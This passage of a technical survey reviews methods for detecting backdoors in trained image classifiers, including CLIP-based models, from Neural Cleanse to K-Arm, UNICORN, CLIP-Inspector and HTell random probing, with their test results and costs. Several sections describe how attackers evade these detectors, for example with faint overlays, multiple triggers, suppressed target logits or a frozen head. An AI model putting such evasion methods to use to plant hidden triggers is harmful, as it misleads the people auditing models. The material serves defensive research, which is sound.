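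The match was much worse for the other two networks. The recovered triggers differed from the originals in position and appearance, and their norms were about one-eleventh and one-sixth as large. They also activated largely different neurons. For each trigger, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most, then divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The result was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the *BadNets*-style networks but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the other two. The attack had apparently left those two networks open to a range of triggers, and the search found the smallest.

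This matters for repair but not for detection, which requires only that the recovered trigger have a small norm. When the researchers switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger in the Trojan Square model, that trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images.

Retraining on correctly labelled images that carry the recovered trigger, which *Neural Cleanse* calls unlearning, worked better. *Neural Cleanse* trained the network for one more pass on a tenth of the original training images, with the trigger added to a fifth of these. (PubFig has few images, so its whole training set was used.) The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on GTSRB. The same training with clean images alone left the four *BadNets*-style backdoors working on at least 93% of triggered images, so the improvement there came from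 the recovered trigger. In the two Trojan networks, clean images alone reduced the attack's success rate to 10.9% and 0%.

### Computing cost

The running time grows with the number of labels. On one Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label for YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283. A full analysis of the larger Trojan networks could take up to 17 days.

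Neural Cleanse shortens the full analysis by stopping most searches early. In the YouTube Face network, the first few rounds of optimisation already gave a rough ranking of the labels by norm, and the target label settled near its final rank after about 12 rounds. The program first runs every search only until the hundred labels with the smallest norms are mostly the same from one round to the next. It then completes the searches for those hundred and another hundred chosen at random, to estimate the normal spread. The two stages took 35 and 44 minutes, about 1.3 hours in total. The target label scored 3.92, compared with 3.91 in the full analysis, and false flags fell from 23 to 9.

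Running time is still a problem on recent hardware because networks have grown too. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* reports that the analysis took an average of just under four minutes for an MNIST model and about 70 minutes for a GTSRB model on a more recent processor. It took more than 24 hours for a vision transformer, a type of large image network, trained on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet.

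### Other networks and larger tests

The original experiments covered few network designs, most of them shallow. Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on four larger ones, with 19 to 152 layers, using CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Their small white trigger should have been easy to detect, since it covered 3.5% of the image and worked on every source class. For each design and dataset, they trained one clean and one backdoored network. Neural Cleanse classified both networks correctly in only one of the eight pairs, the 19-layer design on CIFAR-10. In two pairs it flagged both networks, and in the other five it flagged neither.

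The gap between the clean and backdoored scores generally narrowed as the networks got deeper. In deeper networks, the recovered triggers also looked more like typical features of the target class than like the white shape the researchers had planted. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. Eight pairs are too few to show how often the method fails or whether depth is the cause, but these failures occurred with the kind of trigger it was designed for. Qiu and colleagues still rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three model-inspection methods they examined.

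Guo and colleagues found that the method almost completely fails when the size, shape and location of the trigger vary. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Wang and colleagues also detected triangular and checkerboard triggers on GTSRB, as well as squares of randomly coloured pixels on four datasets. The conclusions may differ partly because Guo and colleagues also wanted the search to restore the planted trigger accurately. They found that many of the false triggers it returned were scattered across the image or very large, while others covered the road sign itself.

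Their own method, TABOR, adds penalties for these features to the quantity the search minimises. It also replaces the mask norm with a score that accounts for the trigger's shape and how reliably it works. The penalty for covering the main object relies on their assumption that attackers put triggers in a corner, so an attacker who knows this could put the trigger elsewhere.

The 2026 paper on random probing contains a much larger test, on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks. The detection rate is the share of backdoored networks for which the method found the target label, and a false alarm is a clean network that the method flagged as backdoored.

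| Dataset | Backdoored / clean networks | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 / 20 | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 210 / 77 | 53% | 18% |
| GTSRB | 840 / 91 | 54% | 13% |
| TinyImageNet | 280 / 44 | 61% | 16% |

The low detection rates partly reflect the choice of attacks. Neural Cleanse did well against *BadNets* patches, but many of the networks had triggers, such as image warps, that don't fit the stamping formula. The false alarms are harder to explain this way because they occurred on clean networks. The researchers had even adjusted the detection threshold for each combination of dataset and network design, using other models they knew to be clean or backdoored. A buyer with a single unfamiliar model could not adjust the threshold this way.

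Results from the TrojAI programme, where outside teams competed on sets of models it supplied, are more favourable to the general approach. Reese and colleagues report that methods based on trigger inversion, the search for a pattern that acts as a trigger, performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. These methods were later and more refined than Neural Cleanse, but still needed a lot of computing and careful tuning to find meaningful patterns.

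### How large a trigger can be

A larger trigger weakens the shortcut argument because it raises the limit on δ(t). Wang and colleagues tested this on 32 × 32 pixel GTSRB images by enlarging the white square from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 × 16 (25%). The recovered trigger grew with the planted one. Once the planted trigger exceeded 14 × 14 pixels (19% of the image), the recovered trigger's norm was indistinguishable from those of the other labels, and the index fell below 2.

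The method detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image on YouTube Face but only 18% on MNIST. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels. When a network has many classes, it takes a larger pattern to push every image into a class that has no backdoor. The norms for clean labels are therefore higher, and even a large trigger can be unusually small by comparison. MNIST has only ten classes, so its clean norms are lower.

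They argue that people notice large triggers more easily, but concede that an attacker might find a way to make one less obvious. One way is to make it faint. A pattern covering an entire 32 × 32 image with every mask entry at 0.2 has a norm of about 205, slightly more than the 196 of the 14 × 14 square, but it changes each pixel only a little. Qiu and colleagues say that such transparent overlays easily defeat Neural Cleanse.

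The size of a planted trigger is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest trigger that works, because the network may have learned to respond to a small part of what was planted. In the experiments on CLIP, one backdoor used a pattern blended into the image, and the recovered mask had a norm of 575. This was about 19,600 less than for the other labels and the clearest difference among the four attacks. For Trojan Square, the planted trigger had a norm of 3,481 and the recovered one had a norm of 311. A defender cannot know beforehand whether a large trigger has left such a small shortcut.

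### More than one trigger

An attacker can also plant several backdoors with different target labels. Each one lowers another norm, which can change the median and MAD used to score every label. In the earlier example, suppose three labels have backdoors and the norms are 16, 16, 16, 85, 95, 105, 115, 125, 140 and 150. The median is still 100, but the MAD rises from 25 to 32.5. Each of the three labels now scores 1.74, so the defender flags none of them, although a single backdoored label would have scored 2.27.

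On GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The method could handle up to 3 of 10 labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues found that above these limits the search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and on GTSRB all the infected labels had smaller norms than the clean ones. A cautious defender could therefore inspect the recovered patterns instead of relying on the index, or repair every label. When all 43 labels in the GTSRB network had backdoors, unlearning all the recovered triggers reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

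When several triggers lead to the same label, one run of the search can miss some of them. The researchers tested this on GTSRB with nine triggers, each a white square in a different position. One run found only one trigger, which was enough to detect the backdoor but not to repair the network. After three rounds of detection and unlearning, all nine triggers worked less than 5% of the time.

### Triggers for chosen source classes

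Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that redirects images of every class. A trigger trained to work only on stop signs doesn't do this, so the search has to enlarge the mask until the pattern also works on all the other signs. The mask's norm may then be no smaller than that of a clean label.

Wang and colleagues suggest running the search separately for each pair of source class and target label, using only images of the source class, and applying the same outlier test to the norms of the triggers found for all pairs. This worked on an MNIST network with a backdoor for a single pair. But it multiplies the computing time by the number of labels, so the 5.2 hours for YouTube Face would become more than nine months. They believe a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the extra factor to the logarithm of the number of labels, but they leave the detailed evaluation to future work. *Detection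 of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) bases its whole method on class pairs.

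## Searching over class pairs, other kinds of trigger and missing data

Neural Cleanse works best when one small patch redirects images of every class to one label, and when the defender has clean images of those classes. Attackers can choose other triggers, and defenders may have the wrong images or none. Later researchers still searched for a trigger but changed what they looked for, how they divided the search time or what data they used, and most of them replaced one assumption with another.

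### Triggers for a single source class

An attacker who only wants to misdirect stop signs can put the trigger on stop signs alone. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis therefore search for a separate pattern for each pair of source class s and target label t. For each pair they look for the change v that solves

minimise d(v) subject to (1/|Dₛ|) Σ 1[f(x + v) = t] ≥ π

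The sum runs over Dₛ, the defender's clean images of class s, and 1[…] equals 1 when the model gives the changed image label t and 0 otherwise. d(v) is the size of the change, and π is the share of images that must get label t, usually 0.8. The method targets triggers too faint for people to notice. It adds v to the whole image and clips the result to valid pixel values, whereas Neural Cleanse replaces pixels under a mask.

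Starting from v = 0, the search raises the average probability of t until the share of images with label t reaches π. It uses the probability because a tiny change to v usually alters no labels, so a count of labels gives no useful gradient. The search does not penalise a large v, but v stays small for a backdoored pair because the share reaches π only a short distance from zero.

With K labels, the defender obtains K(K − 1) sizes and has to decide whether the smallest is suspicious. The researchers convert each size to its reciprocal, r = 1/d(v), so that suspicious pairs have large values. They then fit a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive numbers, to the values for normal pairs. A single target label can account for at most K − 1 of the pairs, so they leave the K − 1 largest values out of the fit and correct the curve for the missing upper end. If G(r) is the share of normal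 pairs with a value below r, the chance that a clean model would produce a maximum at least as large as the observed one is

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

The defender reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. With ten labels there are 90 pairs, so p falls below 0.05 only if fewer than about one in 1,750 normal pairs would reach the largest value. The exponent corrects for the number of comparisons, unlike the anomaly index in Neural Cleanse.

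The main test used four groups of 25 CIFAR-10 networks, and the search used 100 clean images per class. The table shows the share of networks each method classified correctly. Neural Cleanse was run in its usual form.

| Networks | Pair search | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four altered pixels, one source class | 92% | 36% |
| Faint chessboard pattern, one source class | 92% | 16% |
| Faint chessboard pattern, nine source classes | 100% | 100% |
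| No backdoor | 100% | 84% |

The two chessboard groups had the same kind of trigger at the same strength, so the number of source classes explains why Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor in one group and only 16% in the other. The result also shows that a faint pattern covering the whole image does not always defeat Neural Cleanse, as Qiu and colleagues had suggested. A variant of Neural Cleanse with a different norm found 56% and 64% of the single-source backdoors, but it also flagged 28% of the clean networks.

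For the pair search, a detection counted only if the method named both the source class and the target label correctly. With the chessboard pattern, it always found the target and got only the source wrong. These errors are understandable because a trigger trained on one class often worked on similar classes too. For the same reason, the largest values have to be left out of the fit. When the researchers fitted the curve to all 90 values, the detection rate fell to between 44% and 52%.

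Ten images per class were enough for the method to detect more than 80% of the four-pixel backdoors. It does not cover triggers that are visible objects, such as a pair of glasses, for which the same researchers developed a different method. The basic version also failed to detect patches that replace part of the image, but a version that adds v to the output of the network's first layer could detect them. The method may raise a false alarm when two classes look very alike, because a small change is enough to turn one into the other.

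### The cost of searching every pair

The number of searches grows with the square of the number of labels. Ten labels require 90 searches, the 43 labels of GTSRB require 1,806, and the 1,283 labels of the YouTube Face network would require about 1.64 million.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis argue that searching over class pairs need not take longer than Neural Cleanse. Each of their searches uses images from one class, while each Neural Cleanse search uses images from all the other classes, so the total number of calculations is the same if both need the same number of steps. In their test, the pair search took an average of 698 seconds per network and Neural Cleanse took 912. But the comparison assumes that Neural Cleanse processes every available image at every step. With more than a thousand classes, a defender could run Neural Cleanse on a sample of the images, and the pair search would then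 be far slower.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that Neural Cleanse took two weeks to search all class pairs in one ImageNet model with 1,000 labels. The search is harder still when an attack has several source classes and several targets. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes UMD, a method for such attacks that computes statistics for each pair and uses them to select likely ones. UMD may still struggle when there are many classes.

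### Making the recovered pattern look like a trigger

A search can also return a pattern that no attacker would have planted. TABOR, by Guo and colleagues, discourages such patterns by adding four penalties to the loss in Neural Cleanse. In the notation used earlier, with mask m and pattern p, they are:

- **Size.** The penalty adds up the absolute values and squares of the mask's entries, and does the same for any colour in p outside the masked area.
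- **Scatter.** The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask entries. Away from the edge of the image, nine isolated pixels score 36 and a solid three-by-three square scores 12.
- **Blocking the main object.** The model should still give the correct label when the area under the mask is blank. If it cannot, the mask probably covers the road sign itself.
- **Unnecessary pixels.** The trigger alone, on an otherwise blank image, should be enough to produce the target label.

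The program raises the weights of these penalties while the pattern still works and lowers them when it fails, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts λ. It then scores each label's pattern with

log(size) + log(scatter) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

where size and scatter are fractions of their largest possible values. The three accuracies measure how often the pattern produces the target label on full images, how often the model recovers the correct label once the pattern is gone, and how often the important pixels alone produce the target label. A low score indicates a compact, reliable pattern that leaves the main object visible. TABOR applies the same median-based outlier test as Neural Cleanse, but to these scores instead of mask norms.

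Guo and colleagues planted white or black squares and Firefox logos of five sizes in the corners of images from GTSRB and a 50-class part of ImageNet. They measured how closely a recovered mask matched the planted one with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the recovered area that belongs to the trigger) and recall (the share of the trigger that the method recovered). For an 8 × 8 white square in the bottom right corner of GTSRB images, TABOR scored 0.97 and Neural Cleanse 0.58. Logos on ImageNet were much harder to recover, and TABOR never scored above 0.42 on them.

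The researchers concluded that TABOR could detect in every setting whether a network had a backdoor, though in backdoored networks it typically also flagged some labels that the backdoor did not target. Their main comparison has only one clean case per dataset, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. TABOR did worse when Shen and colleagues independently tested it on image classifiers from the TrojAI competition. Its AUC was 0.81 in the first round but between 0.55 and 0.59 in the next three, little better than guessing, and it raised many false alarms. Triggers there could have a fixed position relative to a sign in a street scene, whereas TABOR is designed for triggers in a corner of the image. Many of the competition's triggers also worked only on images from one source class.

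### One search for all labels

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, avoid searching label by label. A trigger that works on every image makes the model's outputs nearly identical, whatever the target label is. Their Scalable Trojan Scanner therefore looks for the patch that brings the outputs closest together. It minimises

Σ ‖y(x′ⱼ) − y(x′ₖ)‖₂ + λ·‖α‖₁

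over all pairs of stamped images x′ⱼ and x′ₖ, where y is the list of probabilities for all labels and α gives the opacity of each pixel in the patch. The defender chooses a maximum patch size. One search is enough for ten labels or a thousand, and the images need no labels.

The scanner then counts how often the model gives each label to the stamped images. If pᵢ is the share that receive label i, the entropy score is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when all images receive the same label and reaches its maximum, log₂ C, when they are spread evenly over C labels. Suppose a trigger fails on at most a share δ of the images. The score is then highest if the failures are spread evenly over the other labels, which gives the limit

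−(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) − δ log₂(δ/(C − 1))

For δ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.135 with 43 labels and 0.113 with ten. The defender flags any model that scores below it. Neural Cleanse compares labels within a model, but this threshold depends only on the number of labels and how reliable the defender expects a trigger to be.

Harikumar and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks on each of GTSRB and CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, the clean networks scored between 4.85 and 5.04 and the backdoored ones at most 0.011. The scanner classified every network correctly on both datasets, for an F1 score of 1.0, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.68 and 0.96. Scanning ten GTSRB networks took about two hours, compared with more than nine for Neural Cleanse.

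Neural Cleanse's F1 score of 0.68 on GTSRB makes its measurements look worse than they were. All the backdoored networks had an anomaly index of at least 11.6, so the method must have caught them all at the usual threshold of 2 and also flagged nearly all the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the highest index for a clean network was 2.56 and the lowest for a backdoored one was 22.98, so a threshold between those values would have separated them perfectly.

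The test was also easy for the scanner, because the networks had only four main layers, the patches were at most 8 × 8 pixels, and every trigger worked on images of all classes. A trigger that affects only stop signs would leave the other images with a variety of labels, so the entropy would stay high. The maximum patch size also matters, because a pattern that covers the whole image would make any network output the same label every time.

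The scanner does not always recover the planted patch. For each of ten GTSRB networks, the researchers ran the search from 50 random starting patterns. All the resulting patches worked about equally well, but they usually fell into four to six groups, and only some resembled the original.

### Giving promising labels more time

K-Arm, the method of Shen and colleagues, considers both single labels and class pairs but does not complete every search. For N labels, there are N searches for triggers that work on all classes and N(N − 1) for triggers that work on one class, so N² in total. The method is named after the problem of a gambler choosing among several slot machines, or "arms", without knowing which pays best.

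The program first runs two rounds of each search. A round ends when it finds a smaller trigger that still works on at least 99% of the images, or after ten passes over the images without success. The program then runs one search at a time. In 70% of cases it chooses the search with the highest score, which is higher for triggers that are small and for those that have shrunk quickly. In the other 30% it chooses at random, so a target label whose trigger shrinks slowly at first can still get more rounds. This is the main difference from the shortcut in Neural Cleanse, which drops most labels for good after a few rounds. In about 30–40% of a sample of backdoored TrojAI models, the target label did not yet have the smallest trigger after two rounds.

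Two further steps account for much of K-Arm's performance. The first uses a side effect of poisoning to rule out labels. Because the network was trained on images of many classes labelled as the target, it tends to give the target a fairly high logit even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a label only if its logit ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. For class pairs, the target label has to rank that high for 90% of the source-class images. On ImageNet, this reduced the number of single-label searches from 1,000 to 20.

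The second step helps distinguish backdoors from natural similarity between classes. If a small pattern turns class A into class B because the two look alike, a small pattern can usually turn B into A too, whereas a backdoor tends to work in only one direction. K-Arm therefore runs the search both ways and favours pairs for which the results differ.

The table shows results on 3,231 models from the first four TrojAI rounds, whose triggers were coloured polygons. A dash means the method was too slow to test or Shen and colleagues did not use it in that round.

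| Method | Accuracy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Time per model, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | – | – | – | over 8 hours |
| Neural Cleanse, early selection | 71% | 51% | 58% | 55% | 62 minutes |
| TABOR | 80% | 55% | 60% | 60% | over 8 hours |
| K-Arm, basic | 90% | 76% | 79% | 82% | 33 minutes |
| K-Arm, logit ranking | – | 75% | 79% | 80% | 2 minutes |
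| K-Arm, logit ranking and two-way search | – | 89% | 91% | 89% | 6 minutes |

The logit ranking produced most of the speedup, and the two-way search improved accuracy. On the competition's hidden test models, K-Arm ranked first in two rounds and second in the other two. On ImageNet models with a trigger for all classes, it took 224 seconds per model, compared with 61 hours for Neural Cleanse.

K-Arm's final decision is less general than its search because it relies on a fixed limit. K-Arm flags a model if the smallest trigger has a mask norm below 300 for the TrojAI models or 350 for ImageNet. The researchers examined the effect of this limit on 40 TrojAI models known to be clean or backdoored. A buyer with one unfamiliar model has no such examples, and the right limit may depend on the size of the images. Even after many rounds of the search, the smallest trigger belonged to a label other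 than the target in around 10% of the backdoored models.

An attacker can also train the network to keep the target's logit low on clean images. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 models, a moderate version of this attack reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, and a stronger one reduced it to 40%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to 71.4% under the moderate version and 65.5% under the stronger one. A buyer who had agreed on a required accuracy beforehand might therefore reject such a model even without detecting the backdoor.

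### Filters, warps and other triggers

A search for a mask and a pattern cannot describe a trigger that tints the whole image or bends it slightly. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extend the stamping formula to cover these cases:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ(x) = x, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. A suitable φ can turn a change that affects every pixel, such as a warp, into a small patch in the new representation.

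The defender does not know which representation the attacker used, so the program searches for φ as well as m and p. It uses one neural network for φ and another for φ⁻¹, and trains both during the search. Such a flexible search could turn any picture into one of the target class, so Wang, Mei and colleagues restrict it in several ways. Converting an image and converting it back must nearly restore the original, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the stamped image must still look like the original.

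The remaining restriction concerns the network's internal activity. In a backdoored network, the trigger strongly affects part of the activity in a late layer, and that part alone determines the label. So the program keeps a tenth of the activity from an image stamped with the trigger, takes the rest from a different clean image, and requires that the network still give the target label. In tests with one network design, dropping this requirement reduced the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 94% to 65%.

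The researchers tested eight attacks on nine network designs, using ten clean images per class for the search. The recovered triggers worked on an average of 95.60% of new images. The table compares UNICORN with Neural Cleanse for one CIFAR-10 network design.

| Trigger | UNICORN | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 99.6% | 92.4% |
| "Kelvin" photo filter | 94.6% | 67.5% |
| Slight warp | 99.95% | 61.9% |
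| Coarser colour values | 99.3% | 55.8% |

These figures are success rates for recovered triggers and do not measure how often UNICORN detects a backdoor. A defender has to tell a backdoored label from a clean one, and a flexible search may find working patterns for both, as Neural Cleanse did in the experiments on CLIP. UNICORN still searches label by label and trains two extra networks for each label.

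### Models that find several objects

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label. A trigger may change the label of one object, make objects disappear or produce boxes where there is nothing. The defender has to consider which objects to change and where to place the trigger, so a search for one pattern that changes a single label for the whole image does not fit this task.

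ODSCAN, published in 2024, makes the problem manageable by assuming that a trigger acts locally and turns objects of one class into another. It selects likely class pairs, then searches for the trigger's shape and colour. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, methods designed for image classification perform much worse on object detectors.

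The same paper shows how much ODSCAN's accuracy depends on the type of attack. The paper tests it on attacks in which one trigger affects the whole scene, for example by hiding every object or filling the picture with false detections. ODSCAN labelled every model clean in all twelve combinations of attack, dataset and detector design. Half the models in each combination had a backdoor, so its accuracy was 50%.

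These attacks have no particular pair of classes for ODSCAN to find. ODSCAN is also designed to find a patch of one solid colour, while some of the triggers had a pattern such as a chessboard. Increasing the search steps from 30 to 100 did not help. In further tests that included attacks on individual objects and two other detector designs, ODSCAN's average AUC was 0.58. The researchers used the settings from the original ODSCAN paper and were promoting a rival method, so better tuning might have improved its results. But tuning would not make its assumptions fit the scene-wide attacks.

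### Searching with few images or none

All these searches need images on which to test a trigger. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a method that needs fewer. For each label, the method searches for one pattern that works on many images and, separately, for a pattern for each individual image, then compares the results. If the label is the target of a backdoor, both searches should take the same shortcut, so their results should be similar. When Shen and colleagues tested this method on TrojAI models, its accuracy was 85% in the first round and 60% to 65% in the next three.

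DeepInspect, which Chen, Fu and colleagues published in 2019, works without the original images. It first uses the model to construct inputs that the model confidently assigns to each label, and treats these as substitute training data. It then trains a generator network to produce a trigger for any requested label, and checks whether one label needs an unusually small change to the input. DeepInspect is faster than Neural Cleanse because a single generator serves all labels. However, the substitute images reflect only what the model has learned and may differ greatly from real ones.

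*CLIP-Inspector* uses real images of unrelated things instead. It deals with a customer who pays a provider to adapt CLIP to new classes. The provider leaves CLIP's image and text networks unchanged and trains only a small additional network, which adjusts the text description of each class to suit the input image. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that network. The auditor receives the model's weights, a list of possible target labels and 1,000 unlabelled images from a public collection that show none of the listed classes.

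For each label c, the auditor searches for a faint pattern δ that minimises

−[l_c(x + δ) − max l_k(x + δ)]

averaged over the images. Here l_c is the model's score for label c, and the maximum covers all other labels k. This margin loss rewards a pattern for pushing the target's score above that of its strongest competitor. No pixel may change by more than 4/255 of its range, and the search takes only 32 steps.

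*CLIP-Inspector* limits the size of the patterns and compares how well they work, unlike Neural Cleanse, which compares the sizes of patterns that all have to work. In one backdoored model, the pattern for the target label succeeded on 95% of the images, compared with 28% for the best pattern for any other label. The auditor gives each label a score that increases with its success rate and decreases with its average loss. A score more than two standard deviations above the mean indicates a backdoor.

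The researchers trained one clean and four backdoored models for each of ten datasets. *CLIP-Inspector* classified 47 of the 50 models correctly and identified the right target in 37 of the 40 backdoored ones. A detector that always reported a backdoor would have been right 40 times, so the AUC is more informative. CLIP-Inspector's AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, the improved search from Tao's paper.

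One of the three errors was a false alarm on a clean model for recognising types of aircraft. The other two were missed backdoors in models that classify textures and satellite images. CLIP was relatively inaccurate at all three tasks, and the researchers suggest that backdoored labels stand out less when the model already confuses the classes.

The number of images mattered more than their subject. With 1,000 unrelated images, the recovered triggers for one attack worked 95% of the time on average, compared with 99% for images from the right domain. The average fell to 89% with 500 unrelated images and 60% with 100. Unrelated images are suitable here because the planted triggers also work on them. A trigger that works only on stop signs might have no effect on images without them.

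The auditor's task was also easier in the tests than it might be in practice, because each search covered at most 50 labels and always included the true target. Scanning 50 labels took just under an hour on a powerful graphics processor, so scanning a model with 1,000 labels could take most of a day.

Finally, the researchers tried an attack designed to evade the search. A gradient-based search is easier when patterns close to the planted trigger also work, and the TrojAI final report notes that a backdoored model's output often changes little around triggered inputs. The new attack removes this advantage by adding correctly labeled images with a slightly altered trigger to the training data, so the model learns to respond only to the exact pattern. The researchers report that *CLIP-Inspector* still found eight of ten such backdoors. They counted one as missed because its recovered trigger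 worked on only 31% of images, but counted another as found at 32%, so seven may be a fairer count. The attack also reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 99% to 64%.

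## Comparing the model's responses across labels without rebuilding a trigger

Searching for a trigger requires assuming something about its form, such as that it is a small patch or a faint pattern. Other methods look instead for an effect that most backdoors have on the model. For example, a network trained on stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" learns to choose "speed limit" even when it detects the features of a stop sign. The network divides the space of possible internal features into one region per label, and the backdoor tends to enlarge or distort the target label's region. A defender can feed the model inputs that resemble no real image and check whether one label responds much more strongly than the others. This check does not show what the trigger looks like, so the defender cannot use it to repair the model.

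### Feeding random numbers to the last layers

The random-probing method from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, called HTell, is the simplest of these. It splits the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns that list into one logit per label. In many networks, the head is a single layer. The inspection has four steps:

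1. The program sends 32 images of random noise through the feature extractor to find the rough range of its outputs.
2. It generates random lists of numbers, or probes, to suit that range. If the outputs are never negative, it usually draws each number uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it draws from a normal distribution centred on 0.
3. It feeds the probes straight into the head and averages the probability of each label over all probes.
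4. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, it flags the model and names that label as the target.

For a head with a single layer, the expected result follows from the weights. The logit of label i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ + bᵢ

where hⱼ is the j-th number in the probe, wᵢⱼ is its weight for label i, and bᵢ is a constant called the bias. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a mean of ½, so the expected logit is

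E[zᵢ] = ½ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ + bᵢ

Take a head with four input features, the last of which responds to the attacker's sticker:

| Label | Weights | Sum of weights | Bias | Expected logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.6, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Warning | −0.4, 0.5, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Speed limit | 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 21%, 23% and 56%. HTell averages the probabilities rather than the logits, which gives nearly the same result here. On a clean image, the fourth feature would be near zero, so its large weight would have no effect. But a random probe sets it to ½ on average, as if the sticker were partly present in every input.

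Real heads have many more inputs, so small differences in weights add up. ResNet18, a common image network, passes 512 numbers to its head. If the target's weights are on average 0.01 higher than another label's, its expected logit is 2.56 higher, which multiplies its odds relative to that label by about 13.

With probes centred on 0, the expected logit is bᵢ, whatever the weights. The weights still affect the logit's variance, which is σ² Σⱼ wᵢⱼ², where σ is the standard deviation of the probe's numbers. A label with unusually large weights, positive or negative, will therefore have the highest logit by a wide margin on some probes. For PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet18, the researchers replaced the average probability with the square root of the summed squared probabilities, which counts strong responses more heavily.

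### How well random probing works

The researchers built a collection of more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, covering 21 attacks, 14 network designs and four datasets. The main results come from 4,850 of the backdoored models and 426 of the clean ones. HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoors and falsely flagged nine clean models (2.11%). It took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model on a graphics processor. The false-alarm rate is a more serious problem when backdoors are rare among the models a defender inspects.

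HTell also worked when the attacker had tampered only with the feature extractor. In two such attacks, the user downloads a backdoored feature extractor and trains a new head for their own task. HTell identified the target label in 119 of the 120 classifiers built this way.

The choice of probe matters a great deal. The table shows detection and false-alarm rates for four network designs.

| Network | Uniform probes: detected / false alarms | Normal probes: detected / false alarms |
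|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 99.1% / 1.1% | 81.3% / 8.2% |
| VGG16 | 98.7% / 0% | 75.0% / 12.5% |
| EfficientNet | 62.5% / 10.0% | 96.8% / 0% |
| PreActResNet18 | 57.1% / 9.1% | 98.1% / 1.1% |

The range of the features usually indicates which kind of probe to use, but not always. SqueezeNet's features are never negative, yet it needs normal probes because its head discards negative values and averages the rest. How the responses are summarised matters less. Across the whole collection, averaging each label's probability gave 98.99% detection and 5.2% false alarms, while counting how often the model predicted each label gave 96.49% and 4.9%. Recording only each label's single highest response was clearly worse, at 83.71% and 13.0%.

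HTell inspects a model without any data, but setting it up requires data. The researchers trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the probes, the summary and the threshold for each network design. They acknowledge that this can be difficult for a new design. The thresholds also depend on the task. In the tests with downloaded feature extractors, HTell flagged a ten-label classifier if one label's average probability exceeded 0.179, and a 43-label classifier if it exceeded 0.081. If the probability were spread equally across the labels, each label would average 0.1 and 0.023, respectively.

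The operator of a model repository could rank similar models and examine the most suspicious first, instead of using a fixed threshold. The researchers tried this on mixtures of clean and backdoored models. Average precision, which is 100% when every backdoored model ranks above every clean one, was at least 91% for CIFAR-10 and 99% for GTSRB.

Weak poisoning is harder to detect. In a test on three sizes of ResNet with patch triggers, HTell found all 48 backdoors when 10% of the training data carried the trigger, but 43 of 48 when only 1% did. Looking for one dominant label is also unsuitable when every label is the target for some source class. For these attacks, comparing the whole pattern of responses with the average pattern of known clean models found 693 of 700 backdoored models, but this method cannot identify which labels are involved.

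An attacker who knows about HTell can evade it by training a clean model, freezing its head and then planting the backdoor in the feature extractor. This cut HTell's detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point and the attack succeeded slightly more often. Feeding the probes in one block earlier restored detection to 92.1% and 89.3%. An attacker who expected this could presumably freeze that block as well.

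### Reading the final layer without running it

The expected-logit formula suggests that a defender could inspect the weights of a single-layer head instead of using probes. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this with DFBScanner in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. Most of the same researchers worked on HTell, so the two sets of results are not independent.

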